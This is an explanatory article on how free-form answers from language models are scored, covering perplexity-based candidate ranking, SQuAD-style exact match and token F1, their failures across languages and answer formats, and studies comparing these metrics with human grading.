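# Scoring free-form answers from language models: exact match, token F1 and choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity

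## What is being scored: a model's text and a model's probabilities

Scoring free-form answers means deciding, by a fixed procedure, whether an answer that a language model wrote in its own words is correct. The model has no list of options to pick from and no passage to copy from. Researchers ask a model thousands of factual questions this way and have a program mark the replies. One common method, text matching, compares the words of the reply with a reference answer, which the dataset stores as correct. Its main forms, exact match and token F1, come from tests in which a system copied its answer out of a passage. Candidate ranking uses the model's probabilities instead of text it writes. The evaluator supplies several possible answers, computes how probable each one is under the model, and counts the answer with the lowest perplexity, roughly the most predictable one, as the model's choice.

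Three models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?", for which the reference answer is "Canberra". The first writes "Canberra", the second writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and the third writes "Sydney". Any informed reader would pass the first two and fail the third. A text-matching program compares only the strings, and the second and third replies both differ from the reference. Candidate ranking compares the probabilities a model assigns to "Canberra" and "Sydney" as continuations of the question, without using the written replies.

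### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Models*, a guide for general readers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), describes the usual way to build that vocabulary. An algorithm starts with every single character, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds that pair as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is big enough. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words and words from languages that the collection barely covers stay in several pieces. A name like "Canberra" might be one token for one model and three for another, which affects any score that divides by the number of tokens.

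Given any text, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. These probabilities add up to 1, and none is exactly zero. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the input is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:" to signal that an answer is due. "Charles" should be a very likely next token, and after it is appended, "Darwin" should be the most likely.

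Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input yields the same text. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature rescales the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and lowering it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding by making the most probable token more likely to be drawn. In a four-token example from Jurafsky and Martin, the leading token has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. Greedy decoding is usually labelled "temperature 0".

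Most applications sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, but tests of factual recall often use greedy decoding because the answers are short and the results are repeatable. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so even without sampling, the answer a model writes may not be the one it gives the highest probability overall. For example, a first token with probability 0.5 may have dozens of different continuations that split that probability between them, while a first token with probability 0.4 leads to a single near-certain answer.

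### Prompts, base models and instruction-tuned models

The input text, or prompt, also affects the reply. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples first, sometimes dozens of them. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested the model InstructGPT both with no examples and with 64 question-and-answer pairs before each question. According to Jurafsky and Martin, such examples seem to help mainly by demonstrating the task and the output format, and even examples with wrong answers can improve results. The format matters most for grading, because a model that has just processed 64 answers like "Canberra" is more likely to reply with a bare name than with a sentence.

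A model's training also affects how it responds. A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Given only a question, it continues with whatever tends to follow such a question in that text, which may be an answer or more questions. Evaluators therefore usually give base models solved examples. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, often followed by a last stage that rewards the replies people prefer. It will answer a question without examples, but often in a full sentence with some background added. Both kinds of model compute a distribution over next tokens, so in principle both scoring approaches apply to either.

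Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text without the probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Outside evaluators therefore have to grade the text these models write.

### Log-likelihood and perplexity

Where the probabilities are available, an evaluator can score any text at all, including text the model would never write. The evaluator appends the answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole string, and reads off the probability of each answer token given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the full answer. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so the standard quantity is the sum of their logarithms, the log-likelihood. For a question x and an answer y made of m tokens y₁ to yₘ:

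log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Every term is negative, or at best very close to zero, so each extra token pushes the total down. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens, and then undoes the logarithm:

perplexity(y | x) = exp( −(1/m) × log P(y | x) )

Suppose that, after the question about *The Origin of Species*, a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.4 and then gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.9 (both figures are invented). The whole answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Its log-likelihood, with natural logarithms, is −0.916 − 0.105, or about −1.02. Dividing by two tokens and changing the sign gives 0.51, so the perplexity is exp(0.51), or about 1.67. Serrano and colleagues interpret perplexity as an average "branch factor". In this example, the model was about as undecided at each step as if it had been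 choosing evenly among 1.67 tokens. Perplexity is 1 when the model predicts a text with complete certainty, and it has no upper limit.

### One formula, two measurements

Perplexity is best known as a way to compare whole models on the same text. The evaluator takes a large body of text that the model did not train on, averages the log-probabilities of all its tokens, and takes the exponential of the negated average. A lower result means that the model predicts this kind of text better. The same arithmetic can also compare candidate answers under a single model. In that case only the answer's own tokens count, often just two or three of them, and the question serves as context without being scored. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, the testing software that Biderman and colleagues maintain, treats these as two separate operations, with text generation as a third.

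*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses both. For general prediction, it averages over 18,523 documents, including books, web pages, Reddit posts, computer code and Wikipedia articles. For question answering, it adds up the log-probabilities of each candidate answer. Doing well on the first measurement does not guarantee doing well on the second. A model may predict ordinary prose very well and still give "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra" after the question about Australia, and one such error would not be noticeable in an average over thousands of documents.

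Comparing perplexities between models requires care because they are averaged per token, and models split text into tokens differently. A common remedy is bits per byte, the text's negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by its length in bytes, which is the same for every model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, uses this measure to track small models early in development. Its evaluation suite computes bits per byte on the reference answer alone, which shows whether the correct wording is becoming more probable but not whether some wrong answer is more probable still.

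### The set of correct answers

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) describes grading a model's written response R to a question Q as deciding whether R belongs to A_Q, the set of all outputs that would count as correct. If A_Q had only one member, the grader could simply compare two strings, but it almost always has more. In the running example, the set includes "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and too many longer replies to list. A dataset stores only a few of these correct answers, and often just one.

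The stored list leaves out more than rewordings, because some questions have several correct answers that name different things. Asked what Beijing was previously known as, a model may reply "Jicheng", which Kamalloo and colleagues note is a credible answer missing from the dataset's list. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, found a question about where the US launches space shuttles whose only reference answer was "florida", though Kennedy Space Center, Merritt Island and Cape Canaveral would all have been right. Recognising "The capital of Australia is Canberra." takes some grasp of paraphrase, while recognising "Cape Canaveral" takes knowledge of the world that the reference answer does not supply.

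Biderman and colleagues call the paraphrase half of this the "Key Problem" of evaluation. The problem is circular because the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the systems being tested. Evaluators can pay people to judge, which is slow and expensive and still produces some errors. They can accept the circularity and let one model grade another. Or they can narrow the task until a simple program can do the marking, by comparing strings with a stored answer or by limiting the model to a short list of candidates. Exact match, token F1 and candidate ranking all take this last approach, and each takes little effort because it replaces the question of whether an answer belongs to A_Q with an easier one.

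### Answers from a passage and answers from memory

How much the easier question distorts the result depends on the kind of test. In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage and a question, and the answer is a span, a run of words from the passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is SQuAD. The passage makes grading much easier because it fixes the wording. If it contains "Canberra", a system that copies will output "Canberra" or something close to it.

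Closed-book questions come with no passage. Roberts and colleagues introduced the term by analogy with a closed-book exam, in contrast to open-book systems, which can search an outside collection of documents. They trained versions of T5, a model from Google, to answer from the question alone, so correct answers had to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. Larger versions scored higher. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the version with 220 million parameters scored 23.8 and the one with 11 billion scored 42.3. *Search From the Start* (2026) still uses the closed-book format. Its tests of factual recall include TriviaQA, NQ-Open (Google search questions with short answers), WebQuestions (also from web searches) and PopQA (questions derived from facts recorded in Wikipedia).

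Scores differ greatly between the two settings. The 32-billion-parameter base model in *Olmo 3* scores 94.5 on SQuAD and 49.0 on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. Both tests used five solved examples, temperature 0 and token F1. The questions also differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of having a passage. *NanoKnow* (2026) isolates that effect better by giving the same small models the same questions with and without a passage. Accuracy rose sharply at every model size when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the models had already trained on the text it came from. On average, the relative gain was smaller for larger models, which fits the finding that larger models retain more of their training text. A low closed-book score therefore largely reflects facts that the model could not produce without help.

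Some of it reflects the grading. A model with no passage to copy from may give a correct answer in any of the forms in A_Q, not only in the wording of the reference answer. Yet, as Kamalloo and colleagues observe, the standard method for marking closed-book answers was designed for reading comprehension.

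## How exact match and token F1 are computed

Both scores come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers wrote questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the paragraph. For the development and test questions, at least two more workers each picked the shortest span that answered the question, so each of these questions has several reference answers, all from the same paragraph.

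### The SQuAD procedure

The official scoring script, available as Hugging Face's *compute score*, first cleans the answer and every reference in the same way, a step known as normalisation:

1. It changes all letters to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation marks.
3. It removes the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. It reduces every run of spaces to a single space.

"The capital of Australia is Canberra." becomes "capital of australia is canberra", and the reference "Canberra" becomes "canberra".

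For exact match (EM), the script gives 1 if the two cleaned strings are identical and 0 otherwise. For token F1, it splits each string at the spaces and counts the words they share, ignoring order. A word that occurs twice in the answer but once in the reference counts as one shared word. The "tokens" here are whole words, unlike the word pieces that a language model processes.

The script compares the answer with each reference and keeps the highest score, so the answer needs to match only one of them. It then averages these scores over all questions, counting skipped questions as 0, and multiplies by 100. *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses this procedure to score QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage.

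### Why it suited copied spans

Answers copied from the passage differ mostly in where the span begins and ends. One system may include a leading "the" or a trailing comma that another leaves out, and the cleaning removes such differences. Token F1 gives partial credit when the spans differ by more than that. Rajpurkar and colleagues listed easier evaluation as one benefit of restricting answers to spans. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, later agreed that F1 is a reasonable score for span-based questions, though not for every type of answer.

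People also disagree about where a span should begin and end. To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references. The human answers scored 77.0 for EM and 86.8 for F1 on the test set. Most mismatches involved inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", which score 0 for EM and 0.67 for F1 when compared.

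Scoring against several references reduces the effect of this disagreement. *MLQA* (2019), which introduced a question-answering dataset in seven languages, rescored systems on SQuAD with only one reference per question. The F1 of BERT-Large, an early language model that selects spans, fell from 91.0 to 84.8, and its EM fell from 80.8 to 72.9. Scores from datasets with different numbers of references are therefore hard to compare, even when the scoring script is the same.

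The cleaning can cause errors when answers do not come from the passage. Because the script deletes punctuation without adding a space, "s-block" becomes "sblock" and shares no words with "s block", a mismatch that Kamalloo and colleagues list among the failures of text matching. Similarly, "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons" and scores 0 against "Napoleon". Cleaning can also make different answers identical. For example, "3.5" becomes "35", and "vitamin A" loses its "A" as if it were an article, so "vitamin" would match it exactly.

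Other cleaning rules avoid some of these problems. *Results Format* for VQA, a dataset of questions about images, specifies a procedure that keeps decimal points, replaces most punctuation with a space and converts number words to digits. Converting number words would have helped the human testers in *Quasar* (2017), who lost points under SQuAD-style scoring for entering "0" where the reference was "zero".

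### How length affects token F1

Suppose a cleaned answer has n words, the reference has r words, and they share c words. Precision is the share of answer words found in the reference, c/n. Recall is the share of reference words found in the answer, c/r. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (c/n) × (c/r) / (c/n + c/r)

The top of this fraction equals 2c²/(nr) and the bottom equals c(n + r)/(nr). Dividing one by the other leaves

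F1 = 2c / (n + r)

or twice the overlap divided by the combined length. *CollabFlow* (2026), which reports token F1 for systems of cooperating AI agents, defines the score directly in this form.

If the answer contains every word of the reference, then c = r and the score is 2r/(n + r). Recall is 1, but each additional word increases n and lowers the score. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has five words after cleaning, and the reference "Canberra" has one. The answer gets 0 for EM and 2/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.33 for F1, although it is correct.

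The loss depends on how many words the answer adds relative to the length of the reference. With k extra words, the formula becomes 2r/(2r + k), which gives these scores:

| Words in reference | No extra words | 1 extra | 4 extra | 10 extra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Extra words lower the score most when the reference is short, as it usually is for factual questions. The score also doesn't depend on whether the extra words are true. "Canberra, founded in 1913" and "Canberra, founded in 1813" both score 0.40, although only the first date is right.

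Small differences in how text is cleaned change these scores. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of "The country is Sweden", which scores 0.40 against the reference "Sweden". That calculation counts "the" as a word, while the SQuAD script drops it and would give 0.50. The wording of the prompt can affect scores far more. In the same paper, changing only the instructions for answering raised one model's average F1 from 18.7 to 52.9 on a test of memory for long conversations.

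### Wrong answers with high scores

Token F1 can give a wrong answer substantial partial credit when it is missing only one word. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a SQuAD question about what, other than many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" shares one word with it and scores 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67, twice as much as the correct sentence about Canberra.

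Another example from Bulian and colleagues concerns two classes of computational problems, NP and co-NP. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and the answer is "P is not equal to NP", which is a different claim. Each has six words after cleaning. They share "is", "not", "equal", "to" and "np", so F1 is 10/12, or about 0.83 (Bulian and colleagues print 0.84). F1 ignores word order, so "np" counts as shared even though it comes first in the reference and last in the answer.

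The problem is worse when the reference is a full sentence. Suppose a dataset stored "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as its reference. After "the" is removed, the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would share four of five words with the reference and get a token F1 of 0.80, while the correct answer "Canberra" would get 0.33.

Two answers can also get the same F1 score when one is correct and the other may be wrong. "Secondary school" scores 0.80 against the reference "secondary school teachers", and Bulian and colleagues consider it correct because the question had already asked which types of teachers were retiring. "O notation" also scores 0.80 against "Big O notation", but the missing word can change the meaning. F1 is computed without the question, so it cannot separate the two cases. Swapping the answer and the reference also leaves the score unchanged, so adding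 a useful detail lowers the score as much as leaving out an essential one.

For these reasons, Bulian and colleagues argue that F1 gives a false impression of measuring degrees of correctness. An answer that scores 0.6 is not twice as correct as one that scores 0.3. An average F1 of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because half the answers could match their references perfectly while the rest share no tokens with theirs, or every answer could score 0.5.

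### Other languages

Three steps in the SQuAD script are written for English. The script deletes only the punctuation marks in ASCII, the basic character set for English text, so a Chinese full stop or a Spanish opening question mark stays in. It removes only English articles, so it keeps the German article "der" but deletes the German preposition "an". It also splits text at spaces, which Chinese and Japanese do not ordinarily put between words.

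*MLQA* adapted these steps. It removes punctuation in any script, and removes articles that are separate words in English, Spanish, German and Vietnamese. Arabic is harder because its article is attached to the following word. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the official rules for MKQA, another multilingual question set, also remove Arabic articles.

The scoring script splits answers at spaces, so it treats an answer written without spaces as one word, and token F1 can only be 0 or 1. For example, the Chinese sentence 澳大利亚的首都是堪培拉 ("The capital of Australia is Canberra") scores 0 against the reference 堪培拉 ("Canberra"), even though it contains the reference. The usual remedy is to count characters instead of words. The sentence has 11 characters, the reference has 3 and they share 3, so F1 is 6/14, or 0.43.

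This change can raise F1 considerably. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) scored the same answers from three models under the older rules and under rules adapted to each script. With the adapted rules, F1 was 22 to 26 points higher in Chinese, 24 to 29 in Japanese and 14 to 17 in Thai. Overall EM hardly changed, because it compares complete strings, however they are divided into tokens.

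Counting characters raises the risk of accidental overlap. Byun and colleagues (2022), who used character F1 for the Japanese dataset *JaQuAD*, argue that the risk is still low because Japanese uses thousands of kanji and each has its own meaning. In their example, a reference of 10 characters and an answer of 13 share five characters, so the F1 is 10/23, or 43.5%. Four of the five belong to a phrase that both strings contain, and only one, 民, matches by coincidence. The English translations of the two strings have a word F1 of 44.4%.

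*A Span-Extraction Dataset for Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2018) uses a stricter count based on the longest sequence the two strings have in common, so order matters. Under that rule, the character that matched by coincidence in the Japanese example would no longer count, and the score would be 8/23, or 35%.

Korean has spaces, but grammatical endings attach to words, so the same noun can appear in many forms. *KorQuAD1.0* (2019) therefore also uses characters. Other evaluations keep whole words for Korean, which makes comparisons between languages misleading. Sok and colleagues report an average EM over 16 models of 3.7 for Japanese and 3.5 for Korean, but an average F1 of 25.1 and 5.4. They warn that their character-level F1 for Japanese and Chinese is not comparable with F1 in the other languages.

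### Aliases and containment

Evaluators have loosened exact match in several ways to accept more correct answers. The mildest is to add aliases, or alternative names, to the list of references and keep the best score as before. Some projects collect aliases automatically from knowledge bases, which are databases of facts. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that these rarely include numbers and common phrases, and that an entry's name may not match the wording of the reference. Longer lists also make it more likely that a wrong answer will match. For example, "Washington" is a fair alias for the US capital, but it would also match an answer that meant the state.

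Containment goes further and accepts any answer that contains the reference. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." now passes, but so does the wrong answer "It is not Canberra but Sydney." The table compares the rules on five possible answers, with "Canberra" as the reference.

| Answer | EM | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Canberra | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
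| It is not Canberra but Sydney. | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Sydney or Canberra | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The correct sentence and the one that denies it get nearly the same token F1, and the undecided answer scores higher than both. All three get the same containment score.

Some papers that use containment acknowledge that it can accept an answer that denies the reference. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer repeated questions in conversation, notes that its rule would accept "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference is Edward Hopper. A language model therefore read all the long answers from one tested model, and an automatic search for negations screened the rest. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports whether a disease name appears anywhere in a response, but only "for completeness", because a model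 may mention a disease to rule it out.

Repeating the question can also earn credit. If the question is which state New York City is in, the wrong answer "New York City is in New Jersey" contains the reference "New York". *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) found 208 credited cases in which the reference was part of the name in the question. A judge model accepted only four of the seven such cases in its sample, compared with about 97% of credited answers overall.

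Without a check for word boundaries, the rule accepts "Romania" when the reference is "Oman". Some versions also accept an answer that is only part of the reference, such as "York" for "New York". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) removed this second allowance and rescored a small Llama model on 35,821 questions. The model's accuracy fell from 37.68% to 36.20%, while that of a version trained with the paper's proposed method fell only from 45.98% to 45.67%, so the looser rule had understated the gap between them.

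Containment still misses some correct answers. Russian country names change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, so a correct answer may not contain the dictionary form. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) describes this failure for the Russian names of Brazil and Portugal. Containment may also make little difference when answers are already short. In *JDocQA* (2024), a set of questions about Japanese documents, it usually changed the verdict on fewer than ten answers in the validation set. The exact-match rule there already removed polite endings such as "desu" ("is").

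### Patterns and answer extraction

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a family of strings. The pattern "s[- ]?block", for example, accepts "s-block", "s block" and "sblock". Voorhees and Tice proposed grading answers with such patterns in 2000, but according to Bulian and colleagues, they also warned that a program cannot easily tell whether a difference in wording matters. CuratedTREC, one of the older question sets that Kamalloo and colleagues used, stores its references as regular expressions. Whoever writes a pattern has to foresee the acceptable variants, because a pattern that is too narrow rejects correct answers and one that is too broad accepts wrong ones. A program that searches for "Canberra" anywhere in the reply also accepts "It is not Canberra", as containment does.

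Another approach keeps the comparison strict but applies it only to the final answer. The evaluator asks the model to put this answer after a label or inside a tag, and a program extracts it. For responses that include reasoning, *BOS Summary* takes the text after "Answer:" and discards anything the model adds as the next turn of the conversation. A long explanation that ends with "Answer: Canberra" can then get full marks.

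Requiring a set answer format makes formatting part of the test. In the rare-disease work, a response without the required diagnosis tag scores 0 even if it names the right disease. That work also applies a loose matching rule to the text inside the tag, which accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. Accepting very short matches under this rule raised the scores of all three tested models and narrowed the differences between them.

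Evaluators combine these choices differently, so the same label can refer to different calculations. *Learning to Remember* (2026) computes "EM" by comparing the sets of words in the two strings, ignoring order and repetition, so "Sydney, not Canberra" would count as an exact match for "Canberra, not Sydney". It also keeps articles, so "The Beatles" does not match "Beatles", although the SQuAD script would accept that pair.

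## Why correct free-form answers lose points

Text matching rejects correct answers for two main reasons. The model may surround the right words with others, as in "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", or it may give a correct answer that the dataset does not list, such as "Cape Canaveral" where the only reference is "florida". Shortening the reply would fix only the first problem. An exact-match score alone does not separate the two, so people have to read the rejected answers to find out how much each contributes to the loss.

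### Regrading 301 questions by hand

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 of the 3,610 NQ-Open test questions at random and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten of these looked up passages in Wikipedia before answering. The other two were both InstructGPT answering without looking anything up, one with no examples in the prompt and the other with 64.

The systems produced 1,490 different question-and-answer pairs. Two members of the team judged each pair using a search engine, without knowing which system had written the answer or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs, mostly because the question was ambiguous, required a list or had an answer that depended on the date. A third person settled those cases. The table shows both versions of InstructGPT and five of the retrieval systems, with all scores in percent.

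| System | EM | Token F1 | Human verdict | Human minus EM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 41.9 |
| DPR | 46.5 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 12.3 |
| FiD-KD | 51.2 | 61.6 | 73.1 | 21.9 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 59.6 | 67.1 | 15.3 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 18.6 |
| EMDR² | 55.8 | 64.5 | 73.1 | 17.3 |

Human grading raised every system's accuracy, by 23 points on average, but the gains were uneven enough to change the ranking. InstructGPT with examples moved from second-to-last place to first, and InstructGPT without examples rose from last place, at 12.6%, to a tie with R2-D2 at 71.4%. A rise that large is far too big to be sampling error. The order among the leaders is uncertain, because with only 301 questions, an accuracy near 73% has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

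Kamalloo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare each metric's ranking of the systems with the human ranking. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.22 for EM and 0.37 for token F1. The two InstructGPT entries account for most of the disagreement. Recomputing tau from the same accuracies without them gives about 0.63 for EM and 0.85 for F1.

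### What the rejected answers looked like

Kamalloo and colleagues took 493 answers that people had accepted but that matched no reference, and sorted them by the reason for the mismatch. In 50.3% of cases, the answer meant the same as the reference but was worded differently. The largest group of these, 11.4% of all 493 answers, added or dropped a minor word or phrase, as with "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". In another 10.1%, the reference appeared intact inside an explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". A further 9.3% differed in the form of a name, as with "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar". Synonyms and punctuation caused other mismatches.

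List questions made up 20.6% of the failures. Some asked for a full list. For the strict nature reserves in the Philippines, for example, the dataset stored only six places. Others asked for one example from a large set, such as a US government monopoly. "The United States Postal Service" is correct, but it was not among the references. This group also included questions with two parts. One asked when the Canadian Pacific Railway was started and finished, and the answer "started in 1881 and finished in 1885" failed to match the reference "between 1881 and 1885".

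Another 15.0% differed in level of detail. Both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" answer the question of when the 50th star was added to the US flag. Either a stadium or its city can answer a question about where a game takes place.

Most of the remaining failures, about 14% of the total, came from faults in the dataset. For example, the correct date for the next episode of *iZombie* depends on when someone asks. The dataset also listed "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the correct answer was "Mestizos".

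The human graders were sometimes lenient. For example, they treated "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as equivalent, which a stricter grader might not have done. The gap between EM and human judgement therefore depends partly on how strict the graders are.

List answers are still hard to score as single strings. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, uses a language model to mark each element separately. Human graders agreed with 92.8% of these marks on 3,313 elements from three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

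### How much of the penalty is format

Comparing the two InstructGPT entries helps separate the effect of style from that of missing references, because both come from the same model. Adding 64 examples raised accuracy under human grading by only 4.4 points but EM by 21.3 points. Of the answers that people accepted, EM rejected 82% without examples and 55% with them. The examples therefore cut this rejection rate by about a third, mostly by showing the model what form of answer to give.

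The counts of failure types give a similar figure. About 50 of the 493 rejected answers contained the reference word for word within an explanation. InstructGPT without examples had about 177 correct answers rejected, so even if all 50 came from it, they would explain only 28% of its rejections. The rest must have differed from the references in some other way, often in addition to being long.

Both estimates are rough. Some answers may have stayed wordy after 64 examples, in which case style accounts for more than a third. The examples may also have taught the model things other than brevity, such as whether to answer with a year or a full date, so some of the improvement may be due to the other cause.

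Even with examples, InstructGPT lost 42 points under EM, compared with an average of 18 for the ten retrieval systems. One likely reason is that those systems drew on Wikipedia, the source of the dataset's reference answers, so their wording was more likely to match the references than wording a model produced from memory.

An earlier competition shows how much systems can lose even when their answers are short. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021), systems answered Google search questions within storage limits. Each question had up to five reference answers. Three people rated each system's answers as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect, and the majority decided.

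Human grading raised the scores of the eight leading systems by 5.7 to 13.5 points, counting only answers rated definitely correct. Min and colleagues examined 50 questions where people had rated an answer definitely correct although it didn't match a reference. In 60% of them, the answer meant the same as the reference, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". In 20%, the question referred ambiguously to a person, thing or event, and in 14% the answer was more or less detailed than the reference. A question could fall into more than one group. Using short answers and several references reduced the penalty but did not remove it.

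Scores in the competition also depended on how strictly people judged the answers. The system with the highest EM scored 54.0% on EM, 65.8% when only definitely correct answers counted, and 78.1% when possibly correct ones counted too. "Possibly correct" answers were right under some interpretation of the question. A list of references can't fully settle an ambiguous question unless someone first decides what the question means. For example, when the question was who has the most Super Bowl rings, the three raters gave three different verdicts on "Pittsburgh Steelers", because "who" could mean a player, any person or a team.

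### When one answer can stand in for another

Kamalloo and colleagues asked whether an answer was true, while Bulian and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether it could replace a given reference. They count an answer as equivalent if it keeps all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous, given the question and the passage. This relation works in one direction, so a more informative answer can replace a shorter reference even if the reverse would lose information, whereas token F1 gives the same score in both directions.

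Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference answer and the new answer. They first decided whether the new answer was completely different from the reference and, if not, whether it could replace it. If it could not, they recorded whether it removed important information, added misleading or superfluous information, or both.

The project collected 23,260 ratings of answers to SQuAD questions, and none of the answers matched its reference exactly. Raters judged 55% of the answer-reference pairs equivalent, and two ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Many of the equivalent pairs share no words. For example, one reference for a predicted rise in sea level is "50–140 cm", and a system answered "0.5–1.4 m". Other pairs are equivalent only in the context of the passage, such as one that uses "Queen Bees" as a metaphor for "women".

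All the answers came from systems that copy spans, and exact match was often too strict even for these systems, which it was designed to score. The effect on total scores was smaller than for InstructGPT because most copied answers matched a reference. XLNet, one of the best systems tested, scored 88.6% under exact match and 96.7% under human grading.

The ratings also support the criticism that F1 only appears to measure degrees of correctness. The paper says in one place that the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar wherever F1 is above zero, and in another that almost all answers with an F1 above zero are equivalent. Either way, the exact value of a non-zero F1 is a poor guide to correctness. When Bulian and colleagues converted F1 into a yes-or-no verdict, the verdicts matched people's judgements on 83% of test pairs with a cut-off of 0.2, but on only 76% with 0.5.

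F1 for the three tested systems was about 7.5 points higher when answers were scored against all the available references, three per question on average, than against only one. Additional references also brought F1 closer to human judgement, but they are expensive to collect.

### BEM, a trained matcher

Bulian and colleagues trained a model called BEM (BERT matching) to reduce the dependence on references. BEM takes the question, the reference and a new answer, and predicts whether people would judge the two answers equivalent. It is based on a 110-million-parameter version of BERT and was trained on 9,090 rated examples in less than five minutes. It agreed with people on 89.7% of test pairs. With only one reference per question instead of all of them, its scores for the three SQuAD systems fell by about 4 points, roughly half as much as F1.

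BEM was more accurate when given the question along with the two answers than when given the answers alone. Adding the passage made it slightly less accurate, possibly because the passage is long and few answer pairs depend on it.

Kamalloo and colleagues tested BEM on their 12 systems. It accepted 276 of the 493 correct answers EM had rejected, and its ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.70 with the human ranking. Its main weakness was long answers. Human graders rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt, and 47 of these were plausible but contained claims the graders could not trace to a source. BEM accepted 18 of the 47. It also rated InstructGPT higher without examples than with them, whereas the human graders did the opposite.

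BEM was trained only on answers copied from passages, so its training data contained no invented details. Bulian and colleagues noticed that when models wrote their own answers, BEM tended to accept extra details even when the passage did not support them. According to *Revisiting NLI* (2025), matchers of this generation also agreed only modestly with people when an answer's wording was far from the reference. Evaluators now mostly use much larger language models to match answers.

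### Longer reference lists and patterns

A simpler fix is to add aliases to the references. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) took them from the knowledge base Freebase and, for TriviaQA, from Wikipedia. "Tim Cook" then counted as an answer to who runs Apple, although the only original reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". The next table shows how the change affected the same system's answers. The system had to find its own passages, even for SQuAD questions.

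| Dataset | References per question, before and after | EM before | EM after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 1.0 → 14.0 | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| Natural Questions | 1.7 → 13.0 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| SQuAD | 1.0 → 5.6 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

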